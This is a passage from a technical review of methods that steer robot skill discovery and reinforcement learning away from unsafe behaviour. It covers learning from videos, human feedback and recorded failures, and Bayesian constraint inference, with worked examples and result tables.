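In the next experiment, the undesirable videos showed rolling or flipping, and DoDont learned to run without doing either. On the cheetah, a hand-designed weight, calculated as a reward for running minus a reward for flipping, did not fully capture the intended behaviour. Kim and colleagues think ordinary running movements sometimes triggered the flipping penalty, which made running harder to learn.

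When the left side of the floor was hazardous and the right side safe, a hand-designed weight of 1 on the right and 0 on the left outperformed DoDont. DoDont used desirable videos of movement to the right and undesirable videos of movement to the left. It mostly kept to the safe side, whereas METRA explored both. There is little reason to use videos when the boundary of the hazard can be specified by hand.

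In the kitchen test, a robot arm had six possible tasks, including moving a kettle and opening a microwave. DoDont completed more of them than METRA, and SMERL and DGPO completed only two or three. A hand-designed weight that summed the rewards for all six tasks was also ineffective. However, DoDont needed far more than four desirable videos here. It used all the recordings in an existing kitchen dataset, plus ten videos of random movements. The test counted only completed tasks, so it provides evidence about usefulness but not safety.

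Three further experiments on the running four-legged robot tested which parts of the method mattered. With only one desirable and one undesirable video, the robot still learned to run in several directions. When the classifier's output was used in the distance limit instead of the reward, performance fell early in training and the robot took a long time to stand up again.

In the third experiment, Kim and colleagues removed the penalty for undesirable behaviour by raising every classifier output below 0.5 to 0.5. In the example above, the hazardous move would again earn more than the safe one, 1.0 against 0.76. The robot had similar trouble learning to run, which shows that the weight has to fall well below one half for bad behaviour. The undesirable videos remained in the training data because a classifier needs both kinds, so the experiment does not show how well an agent could learn from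 desirable videos alone.

*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses only desirable examples. It assigns each recorded motion its own direction in the skill space, and the agent learns to imitate these motions and find related ones. A simulated humanoid learned to walk, run, punch and sidestep, along with variations on each. This keeps exploration near sensible behaviour, but none of the examples shows which variations are undesirable.

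### What the classifier actually recognises

DoDont's videos came from the same simulators in which the agents trained. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such footage is not readily available for real applications and suggest using ordinary or generated videos in future. For the locomotion tests, they made the desirable videos by training an expert on the true task reward for more than 2 million steps. The experiments therefore show that a few videos can convey a goal already written down as a reward, but they did not test how well the method would work with a goal that nobody can specify.

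A classifier trained on so few videos may also rely on an incidental feature, such as floor colour. An agent that sees only camera images needs a coloured floor to work out where it is, and without one METRA cannot learn diverse skills. But if the running and flipping videos show different parts of the floor, the classifier can tell them apart by colour as easily as by posture. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues gave the agent its state directly in the running and flipping tests and showed the classifier images with a plain floor. They kept the coloured floor for the hazard test, where colour was a legitimate clue because the danger was tied to a location.

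In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without this precaution. With a coloured floor and image input, METRA's cheetah flipped in over 70% of episodes and DoDont's in over 35%. They found that the classifier was using the colour of the ground and gave high scores to undesirable behaviour that was not in the videos.

Their own method, FoG, replaces the videos with CLIP, an existing model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The weight is 1 if the image matches "agent stands normally" better than "agent flips over", and 0 otherwise. FoG explored about as widely as DoDont and flipped much less. When the agent observes its state as numbers, a language model can write the rule instead. For the cheetah, it correctly chose the body angle and set the threshold at 90 degrees.

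On image-based tests with hazardous areas, the hand-designed weight again did best. DoDont kept the four-legged robot out of the hazardous area but failed with the cheetah, because its classifier gave uncertain predictions for the starting states, which discouraged exploration. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, but their results agree with those of Kim and colleagues. A hand-designed weight is hard to outperform when the danger is a region with known coordinates, but it does poorly when the danger is a kind of movement.

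Luan and colleagues avoid training a classifier at all. While the agent practises, their method, COLLIE, asks for labels on short excerpts of its behaviour, each of which the labeller marks as bad, neutral or good. It chooses excerpts unlike those that already have labels. In most tests, 40 labels of 20 steps each were enough. To weight a new state, COLLIE measures the distance in the space of $\phi$ from that state to the nearest bad, neutral and good example, $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and calculates

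$$w(s) = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}} .$$

A state at distances 1, 2 and 4 has a weight of 0.33, and one at distances 4, 2 and 1 has 1.67. Distance in this space reflects the number of steps between states, which matters because a standing robot and a fallen one may have almost the same coordinates. When Luan and colleagues built the space from ordinary distances between states instead, safe coverage on the northern-quarter test halved.

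### Discouraged but still allowed

Even a correct weight only lowers the reward for unsafe behaviour and does not forbid it. Suppose a hole lies in the direction that a code specifies, and an episode lasts 50 steps. Each step straight ahead earns 0.95 on safe ground and 0.05 in the hole. Crossing the hole takes 10 steps, so the direct route earns 40 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.05 = 38.5. A detour stays on safe ground, but if each step makes only 75% as much progress, it earns 50 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 35.6, so the robot will walk through the hole. Lowering the weight there to zero, as FoG does, does not change this, because the direct route still earns 38.

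The weight also shrinks negative rewards, so the agent is penalised less for moving against the code's direction in the hole than on safe ground. Moving one unit that way gives a reward of −0.95 on safe ground and −0.05 in the hole.

Luan and colleagues' results show how much this matters in practice. They compared COLLIE with plain METRA, with a modified DoDont and with a weight calculated from the true boundaries. The modified DoDont learned from recordings collected during practice, since no expert videos were available, so its results do not show how the original would have done. The table gives the share of visited floor tiles that were safe:

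| Test | METRA | Modified DoDont | COLLIE | True boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, stay in the northern quarter | 20.4% | 93.4% | 96.9% | 92.6% |
| Ant, stay inside a circle | 23.9% | 36.7% | 80.9% | 94.3% |
| Ant, avoid four holes | 74.7% | 83.2% | 90.6% | 98.9% |
| Cheetah, stay on the right | 48.0% | 86.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Humanoid, avoid four holes | 82.3% | 84.2% | 90.5% | 91.2% |

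Steering made skills much safer in most of these five tests, but the robots entered some forbidden tiles in every test, even when the steering used the true boundaries. For a simulated car among scattered hazards, only 37% of visited tiles were safe with a weight based on the true boundaries, compared with 28% for METRA. A better classifier could not fix this, because the weight already used the true boundaries.

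A robot can achieve a high safe coverage score despite such violations. On the ant's test with four holes, METRA had a slightly higher average score than COLLIE, 1,179 against 1,149, although a quarter of the tiles it visited were inside the holes. The score is the number of safe tiles visited minus the number of hazardous ones, so a robot that visits 2,000 safe tiles and 600 hazardous ones scores 1,400, while one that visits 1,200 safe tiles and no hazardous ones scores only 1,200.

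The weight can also leave safe ground unexplored. With COLLIE, the modified DoDont and even the true boundaries, the ant never learned to reach the area directly behind a hole, and longer codes did not help. Once past the hole, the ant earned the most reward by continuing in the code's direction, and turning in behind the hole would have wasted steps.

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes URSA, a stricter alternative for real robots. The user writes a cost function that is positive only in unsafe states, such as a fall. Training constrains the expected discounted cost of every skill to stay at or below zero, so higher reward cannot compensate for unsafe behaviour. But the user has to define the unsafe states by hand, which the videos were meant to make unnecessary.

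### Asking people to compare or name behaviours

Videos prepared in advance cannot cover dangers that nobody expected. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, collect feedback while the agent is exploring, so that people can react to what it actually does. Their method, HaSD, shows a person two excerpts and asks which is better. It trains a reward network $\hat r$ on the answers by assuming that the person prefers excerpt 1 with probability

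$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total learned rewards of the two excerpts. If the totals are 3 and 1, the predicted probability is 88%. HaSD then adds the learned reward to the skill reward:

$$r = r_{\text{skill}} + \alpha\,\hat r .$$

Because this is a sum, the result depends on $\alpha$. Larger values give safer skills that are less varied and cover less ground. Finding the right value by trial and error would require new feedback each time, so an extended version trains one policy on several values of $\alpha$ and lets the user choose afterwards. The policy also worked for values between those it had trained on, but not outside that range.

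The main test was a round room with four hazardous areas. After the agent had learned its skills, a controller combined them to reach random goals without being told where the hazards were:

| Method | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Skill discovery without feedback | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD nearly halved the cost while reaching almost as many goals. The controller had no information about the hazards, so the improvement came from the skills. SMERL had the lowest cost, but its skills covered too little of the room to reach many goals.

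A program simulated the preferences in this test, scoring each excerpt by distance travelled minus 1 for each step in a hazard. An excerpt that went far and briefly crossed a hazard could therefore outscore one that stayed safely near the start, so some of the remaining unsafe behaviour may reflect the simulated preferences. With only 40 comparisons, HaSD's skills were about as unsafe as those learned without feedback. In a trial with human feedback, the authors made 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour, and the results were similar but noisier.

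HaSD also depends on its underlying skill discovery method. In a harder simulator with five kinds of robot, it balanced safety and coverage well for two of them. The other three barely learned to move around through skill discovery without feedback, and HaSD had to rely mostly on the preference reward.

Comparisons are an inefficient way to teach many different kinds of skill, because learning that one run is better than another doesn't teach the agent anything about jumping. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) therefore presents SRSD, a method in which a person assigns each excerpt to a category such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant. Part of the skill code specifies a category, and the agent earns extra reward when a classifier assigns its behaviour to that category.

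Suppose half of all excerpts are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over $n$ useful categories. A label then identifies a useful behaviour half the time, whatever $n$ is. A comparison about one chosen category is informative only if the first excerpt belongs to it and the second does not, which has a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2n}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{2n}\Big).$$

This is 11% for 4 categories and 3% for 16. The calculation assumes that the program picks excerpts at random, and choosing them more carefully could give better results. Still, an experiment was consistent with the calculation. In a round room where the agent had to learn to reach between 2 and 16 sectors, the skills HaSD learned from comparisons got noticeably worse from 4 sectors upwards, while SRSD still covered every sector.

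On four simulated robots, with 1,400 simulated labels, SRSD's skills were a better starting point for learning new tasks than those of HaSD and the methods without feedback. Before training on the new tasks, SRSD's advantage over HaSD was not statistically clear. SRSD still outperformed a method without feedback with only 40 labels. In a small trial, the authors gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes. Their labels differed from the simulated ones 30% of the time, partly because they accepted runs that ended just outside a target sector, but the resulting skills looked similar.

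None of these results measures safety. SRSD's "irrelevant" label covers both harmless and dangerous behaviour, and its useful categories are whatever the user wants the robot to do. For the cheetah, the useful categories included backflips, which Kim and colleagues had used videos of undesirable behaviour to prevent.

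## Skills learned from recorded successes and failures

Recorded successes and failures can be used to train a reusable component that generates actions. An agent learning a new task then starts with mostly safe actions to choose from, even if nobody has defined a cost function for that task. In contrast, an instruction network changes the rewards an agent receives for its actions, and methods that match good recordings and avoid bad ones usually produce a policy for a single task.

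### Making unsafe actions unlikely

Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) introduced this idea in *SAFER* with the example of a household robot that may drop a sponge but not a cast-iron pot. Writing a violation rule for every household task would be a lot of work, but checking whether a task succeeded is easy. They therefore assume that a new task comes only with a reward for success, so the agent has to learn everything about safety from older recordings in which each step has a safety label.

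Earlier methods learned skills only from recordings of safe, successful behaviour. One of them, PARROT, trains a generative model to give the recorded actions high probability. Slack and colleagues found that PARROT also gave high probability to many unsafe actions, because generative models often assign inaccurate probabilities to data that differ from their training data.

SAFER's generator takes the current state $s$, a code $z$ and a "safety variable" $c$, and outputs an action. It is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns codes drawn from a bell curve into actions. Suppose it computes a sideways movement of $2 + 0.5z$ centimetres in some state. Codes between −1 and 1 give movements of 1.5 to 2.5 centimetres. An unsafe movement of 4 centimetres would require a code of 4, which the bell curve almost never produces. Each code yields only one action, so a skill here is a choice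 among likely actions at each step, not a fixed sequence of actions.

The safety variable consists of eight numbers that another network computes from the last 16 camera images, $\Lambda$. It can capture things that the current image hides, such as the position of an object the arm must avoid. Nobody labels it. It takes on meaning because it helps the generator to separate safe from unsafe actions under the contrastive objective

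$$\max \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q(c \mid \Lambda)}\big[\log p(a_{\text{safe}} \mid s,c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s,c)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c \mid \Lambda)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

The first term makes safe actions more likely and the second makes unsafe ones less likely. The third keeps the distribution of the safety variable close to a standard one, which stabilised training. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold reduction in the probability of an unsafe action improves the second term by the same amount, so that term can keep improving without limit. It was therefore given a weight of at most 0.0001 and frozen whenever training began to diverge.

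On a new task, the generator stays fixed, and a new policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning which code to choose in each state. In the example, it would learn whether 1.5 or 2.5 centimetres works better.

### Results and guarantee

Slack and colleagues built 40 simulated tasks modelled on the board game Operation. In each, a robot arm has to lift an object out of a container without touching the container. The recordings came from a scripted controller with random noise. They then trained policies for 50,000 steps on six of the harder tasks, with a reward for extracting the object and no signal for touching the container. They do not state whether they left these six out of the recordings, so it is unclear how new they were.

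Each entry gives the success rate and the number of violations during training:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | 0%, 2,045 | 0%, 876 | 0%, 1,055 | 0%, 2,736 | 0%, 2,188 | 2%, 756 |
| From scratch, exploring with SAFER's generator | 2%, 6,203 | 2%, 2,240 | 3%, 2,867 | 2%, 4,525 | 1%, 4,669 | 1%, 2,596 |
| PARROT | 0%, 6,332 | 13%, 307 | 26%, 13 | 16%, 541 | 34%, 2,414 | 6%, 932 |
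| SAFER without unsafe examples | 5%, 5,929 | 24%, 1,576 | 27%, 1,039 | 1%, 5,056 | 7%, 2,796 | 12%, 2,085 |
| SAFER | 21%, 610 | 87%, 51 | 89%, 10 | 28%, 455 | 54%, 1,707 | 83%, 7 |

SAFER had the most successes and the fewest violations on every task, although its safety advantage over PARROT on tasks 3 and 4 was smaller than the variation between runs. Removing the unsafe examples raised the average number of violations from 473 to 3,080, which is good evidence that those examples help prevent violations. PARROT averaged 1,757 violations, slightly more than learning from scratch, so skills from safe recordings alone did not make learning safer overall. Without the safety variable, the success rate never exceeded 10% on tasks 2 and 5.

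The paper also gives a theoretical guarantee that all codes within some range around zero produce safe actions. This assumes that each state has a safe action and that training has made every safe action far more likely than every unsafe one. Even then, the proof sketch has a gap. It treats likely actions as those with codes near zero, but a flow can also make actions likely by squeezing many distant codes into a narrow range of actions.

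In practice, the authors chose the range from labelled recordings and allowed up to 15% of the actions inside it to be unsafe. That would permit 7,500 violations in 50,000 steps, far more than occurred on any task. A much narrower range reduced violations further but left the robot too little freedom to succeed. The authors examined this trade-off on task 5, which was also one of the test tasks.

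### Longer skills and skills from comparisons

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, cite SAFER but use codes that each stand for a sequence of ten actions. A separate network predicts each code's risk. Its unsafe training examples are codes that led to a violation within ten steps. All other codes count as unlabelled, because a sequence may end just short of an accident. Before acting, the program draws 512 codes, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk and draws new ones around them, repeating this six times.

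They tested the method on four simulated robots that had to avoid falling or hitting their heads on the ground. It earned more reward per violation than three other methods on three robots, although on the humanoid it barely beat the nearest competitor (0.72 against 0.71). Unlike SAFER, the method has to observe violations during the new task, so the robot still has to fall sometimes to improve the predictions.

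*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) learns skills from comparisons between recordings. It assumes that the people making the comparisons have different goals but agree on what is unsafe. A new policy is then trained to combine the skills, which stay frozen, using only the new task's reward. In six simulated environments, with comparisons generated by a program, the method cut the average safety cost by 97% to 98% relative to training on the task reward alone. It also kept over 90% of the reward earned by a method that knew the true safety signal. Training on an equally weighted sum of the task reward and a reward learned from the comparisons was less safe and earned less reward.

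Lin and Brown proved that any combination of the skills is safe if all users share the safety rule and care about it more than any difference in task reward, the number of comparisons is unlimited, and each skill is optimal. For imperfect skills, they proved an upper bound on the number of violations, which grows as the skills get further from optimal. Randomly flipping some of the comparisons made the agents less safe but hardly affected their task reward.

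*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also starts new learning from a cautious policy, which can come from old recordings. In the reported tests, its agents stayed within their safety limits throughout training, but the method requires a known cost function.

### Pushing actions away from failure

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. They usually learn by cloning successful recordings, so they tend to drift as other cloned policies do. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Adaptive Failure-Informed Learning (AFIL), which records an existing model's failures as it attempts the tasks, so nobody has to decide in advance what kinds of failure to include.

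The underlying model, $\pi_{0.5}$, starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form a plan of action. AFIL adds a second action generator, which makes the model about 13% larger. One generator trains on successful actions and the other on failed ones, and both use the same network for images and language. A single generator that received the word "success" or "failure" in its instruction did worse on all five tasks tested.

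At each adjustment step, the success generator proposes a change $v_s$ and the failure generator proposes $v_f$. The program combines them as

$$v = v_s - w\,v_f, \qquad w = \alpha\,\big(1 - \cos(v_s, v_f)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Successful and failed attempts often begin with the same reach towards an object, and the push disappears during that reach. The push grows when the two generators produce different outputs.

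For a plan with a single number, such as the gripper's sideways position in centimetres, $\alpha = 1$ gives:

| Success generator | Failure generator | Weight $w$ | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.5 | 2 | +2 |
| +1 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | +5 | 0 | +1 |

In one dimension, the push is either absent or at full strength. A real plan has 960 numbers, and the weight can take any value between these extremes. With two numbers, for example, proposals of (1, 0) for success and (0.6, 0.8) for failure have a cosine of 0.6, so the weight is 0.4 and the combined change is (0.76, −0.32). The cosine ignores size, so a failure caused by moving too far in the right direction produces no push, as the last row shows.

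Zheng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with 150 attempts at each. "Corrected" recordings are failures that a motion planner turned into successes:

| Task | Successes only | With corrected recordings | With fixed push | With adaptive push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 71.3% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 84.7% |
| Lift a peg upright | 70.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 90.7% |
| Pull a cube to a target | 60.0% | 92.0% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
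| Place a bowl, then a spoon | 38.6% | 45.3% | 49.3% | 56.7% |
| Place a can, then a banana | 39.3% | 56.0% | 59.3% | 71.3% |

The average success rate rose from 56% to 80%. Corrected recordings, which showed the model how to recover, accounted for 14 points of this increase, and the adaptive push accounted for the other 10. With unfamiliar objects or clutter, the push added 7 to 9 points to the success rate achieved with corrected recordings alone. On the LIBERO benchmark, where $\pi_{0.5}$ already succeeded 96.9% of the time, AFIL reached 98.4%.

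On a real robot arm that had to pick up a yellow cube, the same trained model succeeded in 25 of 50 attempts without the push and 46 of 50 with it. Sixteen of the 21 additional successes came from two of the five starting positions. All these results measure task success, not safety, and the paper states that AFIL does not guarantee safe behaviour.

*TraceFlow* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses stored attempts to guide a robot, without training a failure generator. While the robot works, the program looks up attempts that resemble the current situation, then moves the plan towards the successful ones and away from the failed ones. Each attempt needs only one label, success or failure. A real robot that had to pack three fruits in a fixed order succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts without this guidance and 39 with it. After the researchers added the robot's own attempts to the store, it succeeded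 in 47. The guidance helped only on certain tasks, and the average success rate across 26 simulated tasks stayed at about 35%.

### What examples replace

URSA discovers skills using a hand-written cost and needs no recorded failures. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, a real four-legged robot used it to learn a range of walking skills from five hours of practice. The cost was 0.7 minus a measure of how upright the robot was. A learned weight gave safety priority over reward and variety whenever the robot risked exceeding the limit. When the researchers disabled some of its joints, the robot searched its skills for one that still worked, and URSA outperformed the comparison method in three of five damage scenarios. The researchers did not report how often the robot fell.

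With this formula, time spent upright can offset time spent overturned. If uprightness runs from 0 to 1, an upright robot has a cost of −0.3 and a completely overturned one has a cost of 0.7. Ignoring discounting, a robot could spend 30% of its time overturned and the rest upright, and still have an average cost of zero. In another experiment, the researchers used a cost that never falls below zero, which prevents this offsetting.

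A robot can measure its tilt directly, but it is much harder to write a formula that recognises a bad grasp in a camera image. Examples are most useful when such a formula is hard to write, but someone must still judge what counts as bad. SAFER's labels came from a simulator that could detect contact with the container, and AFIL requires knowing whether each attempt succeeded. The URSA paper suggests learning the safety boundary from data as future work.

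### Where learned skills go wrong

Whether a robot may drop an object depends on the object, and SAFER can only account for this if the recent images show the difference. If a closed pot looks the same empty or full of boiling water, the generator must treat both cases alike. Skills can also be too restrictive. If all the recordings label contact with a container as unsafe, a new task that requires pressing down on a lid may need actions that the permitted range of codes cannot produce. The new policy cannot correct this because the generator is fixed.

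Unrecorded failures are another problem. When Zheng and colleagues classified 424 failures afterwards, 63% were failed grasps, 23% were cases in which the robot attempted nothing, and only one was an object dropped in transit. The failure generator therefore had almost no examples of dropping to learn from. Collecting more attempts adds examples of rare failures only slowly. URSA's cost, by contrast, would register any fall, including a kind that had never happened before.

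A failed recording also shows where not to go, but not where to go instead. If a gripper is between two glasses and every recorded failure hit the left one, a strong push to the right could knock over the other. AFIL's success generator should prevent this, but a strong push can overwhelm it. On both tasks tested, success with a fixed push of 0.2 instead of 0.05 fell slightly below the level with no push.

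For this reason, Zhang and colleagues limit the push to a fraction of the model's own adjustment. In a test that used only successful attempts as guidance, the success rate was 56.75% without guidance, 57.75% with limited guidance and 24.25% with unlimited guidance. Pulling a plan towards good examples can therefore do as much damage as pushing it away from bad ones.

Guidance based on the average of several good actions can steer towards a bad one. In an example from *CS-Pi* (2026), two sets of joint angles put a robot's hand in positions only 0.02 millimetres apart, but averaging the angles puts it 31 centimetres away.

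Attempts that nearly succeed are especially difficult to use because, as *CARF* (2026) points out, they closely resemble successes but contain a critical error. Copying them teaches the error, while training the policy to avoid the whole recording also discourages the many correct steps before it. *CARF* trains the policy to move towards successes and away from near misses, and applies this repulsion during training rather than when the robot chooses an action.

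## Learning constraints from few expert demonstrations

Suppose an expert crosses a permitted area of the floor in 10% of runs. The probability that five recorded runs all miss it is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. For fifty runs it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. If the floor has 20 such areas, a learner that forbids everything the expert never visited will wrongly forbid an average of about 12 of them after five runs and 0.1 after fifty. To have a 95% chance of seeing a given area at least once, the learner needs 29 runs. If the expert crosses that area in only 1% of runs, the learner needs 299.

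Recordings of other tasks can fill some of the gaps in a small set of demonstrations, but someone has to make those recordings too. An instruction network learned to steer a robot from a single pair of videos, but a person had labelled one of them as undesirable. A learner with only a few permitted recordings has to make better use of the actions they leave out.

### Weighing many candidate constraints

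The methods described so far mostly return a single constraint, which looks equally certain whether it came from five recordings or fifty. Bayesian inference instead gives every candidate constraint $C$ a probability and updates it with the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(C \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid C)\,P(C)}{\sum_{C'} P(D \mid C')\,P(C')} .$$

The prior, $P(C)$, is the probability of the constraints $C$ before seeing any data, and the posterior, $P(C \mid D)$, is their probability after seeing the demonstrations $D$. The probability of the demonstrations given the constraints, $P(D \mid C)$, usually comes from the maximum entropy model of an expert who favours better routes.

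Suppose the learner starts out thinking that an area is as likely to be forbidden as permitted, and no recording enters it. What it should conclude depends on how often the expert would have used the area if it were permitted:

| Use of the area if permitted | Probability that it is forbidden, after 5 recordings | After 50 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 10% of runs | 63% | 99.5% |
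| 1% of runs | 51% | 62% |
| Never | 50% | 50% |

If the expert avoids an area on the best route, the learner soon infers that the area is probably forbidden. An area that the expert had no reason to enter stays at a 50% probability of being forbidden, however many recordings there are. The learner can use these probabilities to decide which areas to ask about.

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) applies this approach to demonstrations that may be imperfect and to environments where actions have random outcomes. The method accepts partial demonstrations, even isolated state-action pairs, so it can use data that other methods would discard. The paper also proposes using the posterior to choose which demonstrations to request next and to find policies that work under several candidate constraints. In the paper's tests,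 the method inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and produced safer policies.

The main obstacle is the number of possible sets of constraints. A floor of 100 tiles has $2^{100}$ possible maps of forbidden tiles, too many for any program to check. Papadimitriou and colleagues reduce the work by inferring constraints in parts of the space and then combining them, but their method still requires a finite set of states and actions. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, save computation by not computing a new policy at every iteration. They ask the user to sort demonstrations into ranked groups, and infer from the ranking which constraints exist and how serious each violation is. A few good recordings are not enough for this method, because the groups have to differ in quality.

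### A distribution for every action

For robots with continuous states, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to output a probability distribution for each state and action. The quantity $\phi(s,a)$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the action should be allowed, and the network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution over it:

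$$\phi(s,a) \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} .$$

Beta(2, 1) and Beta(20, 10) both have a mean of 0.67, but their standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.08, so the estimate is much less certain under the first.

The exact posterior is too complicated to compute, so the program looks for the closest distribution $q$ of this simple form. This is called variational inference, and it maximises

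$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D \mid \phi)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\phi \mid D)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big).$$

The first term favours constraints that make the demonstrations probable. The second keeps $q$ close to the prior $p$, which discourages the network from forbidding more than necessary and controls its uncertainty.

In exact Bayesian inference, each new demonstration adds evidence while the prior counts only once, so uncertainty shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. To simplify the calculation, Liu and colleagues replaced the second term with a sum over all recorded state-action pairs. Because that sum also grows with the data, the distributions need not narrow with more demonstrations, which limits their value as a measure of whether the learner has seen enough.

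The same paper introduced the benchmark that Baert and colleagues and others later used, because earlier authors had each built their own environments and expert data. It contains five simulated robots with limits on their position, and a motorway simulator made from 3,041 recorded traffic scenes, with a speed limit of 40 metres per second or a minimum distance of 20 metres. The experts are agents trained with the true constraint, and the program discards any run in which they break it. In the table, each entry gives the share of test runs with a violation, followed by the return collected before any violation:

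| Task | Adversarial method | Anwar and colleagues | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0%, 3,480 | 40%, 3,020 | 0%, 3,810 |
| Ant | 0%, 7,210 | 0%, 8,550 | 2%, 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 100%, 0.9 | 73%, 1.0 | 39%, 6.6 |
| Walker | 0%, 28 | 19%, 127 | 7%, 93 |
| Swimmer | 42%, 578 | 88%, 64 | 59%, 191 |
| Motorway, speed | 14%, −19.3 | 31%, 1.0 | 24%, −0.9 |
| Motorway, distance | 19%, −17.0 | 41%, 2.2 | 31%, 4.6 |

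The variational method broke the constraint less often than Anwar and colleagues' method on six of the seven tasks. The paper attributes this to the variational method's caution, since the agent must satisfy constraints sampled from the whole distribution. It still broke the constraint in about a quarter or more of runs on four tasks.

They also tested the methods on demonstrations that contained violations. On the half-cheetah, results got worse as the share of these demonstrations rose from 20% to 80%. Anwar and colleagues' method handled them best, although it too did much worse at 80%. Small random disturbances to the robots' movements did little harm, and sometimes reduced violations because they led the learner to infer stricter constraints. The benchmark mainly tests the effects of flawed demonstrations, randomness and multiple constraints, so it provides little evidence about how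 many demonstrations a learner needs.

### Asking whether there are enough demonstrations

In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier Bayesian methods for returning an average of the candidate constraints. This average may well be looser than the true constraint, and it doesn't adjust properly to the number of demonstrations. In their method, the user chooses a confidence level $\lambda$, and the learner looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability $\lambda$.

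They treat $\phi(\tau)$ as the share of people who would judge a trajectory $\tau$ safe, again with a Beta distribution. Instead of the mean, the learner uses the value $\phi^*$ that the true share exceeds with probability $\lambda$:

$$P\big(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi^*(\tau)\big) \ge \lambda .$$

The parameters of the Beta distribution work like counts. If $n$ expert recordings all count fully as evidence that a trajectory is safe, and nothing counts against it, the distribution is Beta($n+1$, 1) and $\phi^* = (1-\lambda)^{1/(n+1)}$:

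| Recordings in support | $\phi^*$ at 50% confidence | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Requiring more confidence makes the constraint much stricter with five recordings but hardly changes it with fifty. In the actual method, a network compares the trajectory with each expert recording and scores, from 0 to 1, how much that recording counts for and against it. The stated confidence is therefore only as reliable as the learned comparison.

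This gives the user a way to find out whether to collect more demonstrations:

1. Choose a confidence level and the lowest acceptable return.
2. Infer a constraint at that confidence level and train a policy to obey it.
3. If the return is too low, add demonstrations and repeat.

The test works because a shortage of data makes the learned constraint strict, which lowers the return. But the true constraint may also rule out the return the user wants. The test would then keep indicating that more demonstrations are needed, even though they wouldn't help.

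On the simulated walker, with 80% confidence, the agent earned a higher return with 200 demonstrations than with 100, and a higher one again with 300. Its violation rate fell below 20% in all three cases. The method needed more demonstrations as the required return rose from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and return. A level of 70% to 80% gave the best balance between the two on these tasks.

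The confidence level is the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough, not the proportion of runs without violations. If the learned constraint is too loose, the agent might violate the true constraint in every run or in none, depending on whether its path enters the region that only the true constraint forbids. Subramanian and colleagues take violation rates below 20% as confirmation of the 80% confidence level, but on the pendulum, violations stayed above 30% at a confidence level of 70%. They state that the method cannot guarantee a policy free of violations.

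A more direct check compared the predicted probabilities with the true labels of 500 trajectories, half of them safe. The predictions were better calibrated than those of the variational method on four robots and about equally well calibrated on the pendulum. However, the program is slow because it compares every trajectory the agent produces with every expert recording. The robot experiments took 80 hours on average and used at least 100 demonstrations, which is a lot for a person to provide.

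### Leaving unvisited states unlabelled

A classifier that separates the expert's states from the agent's treats all the agent's states as forbidden, even though an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut also passes through many harmless states. Positive-unlabelled learning instead treats the expert's states as permitted and leaves the agent's states unlabelled until there is a reason to label them.

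The simpler of two methods that Peng and Billard published in 2024 trains the ordinary classifier and then moves its threshold. It assumes that a fixed share $f$ of the visits to any permitted state comes from the expert and the rest from the agent. The probability that a state is permitted is then

$$P(\text{permitted} \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{expert} \mid s)}{f},$$

and this exceeds one half when the classifier's output exceeds $f/2$. Suppose that $f = 0.4$ and that 30% of the visits to some state come from the expert. An ordinary classifier would forbid the state because 0.3 is below 0.5. The corrected probability is 0.75, so the state is permitted. If only 5% of visits come from the expert, the corrected probability is 0.125 and the state is forbidden.

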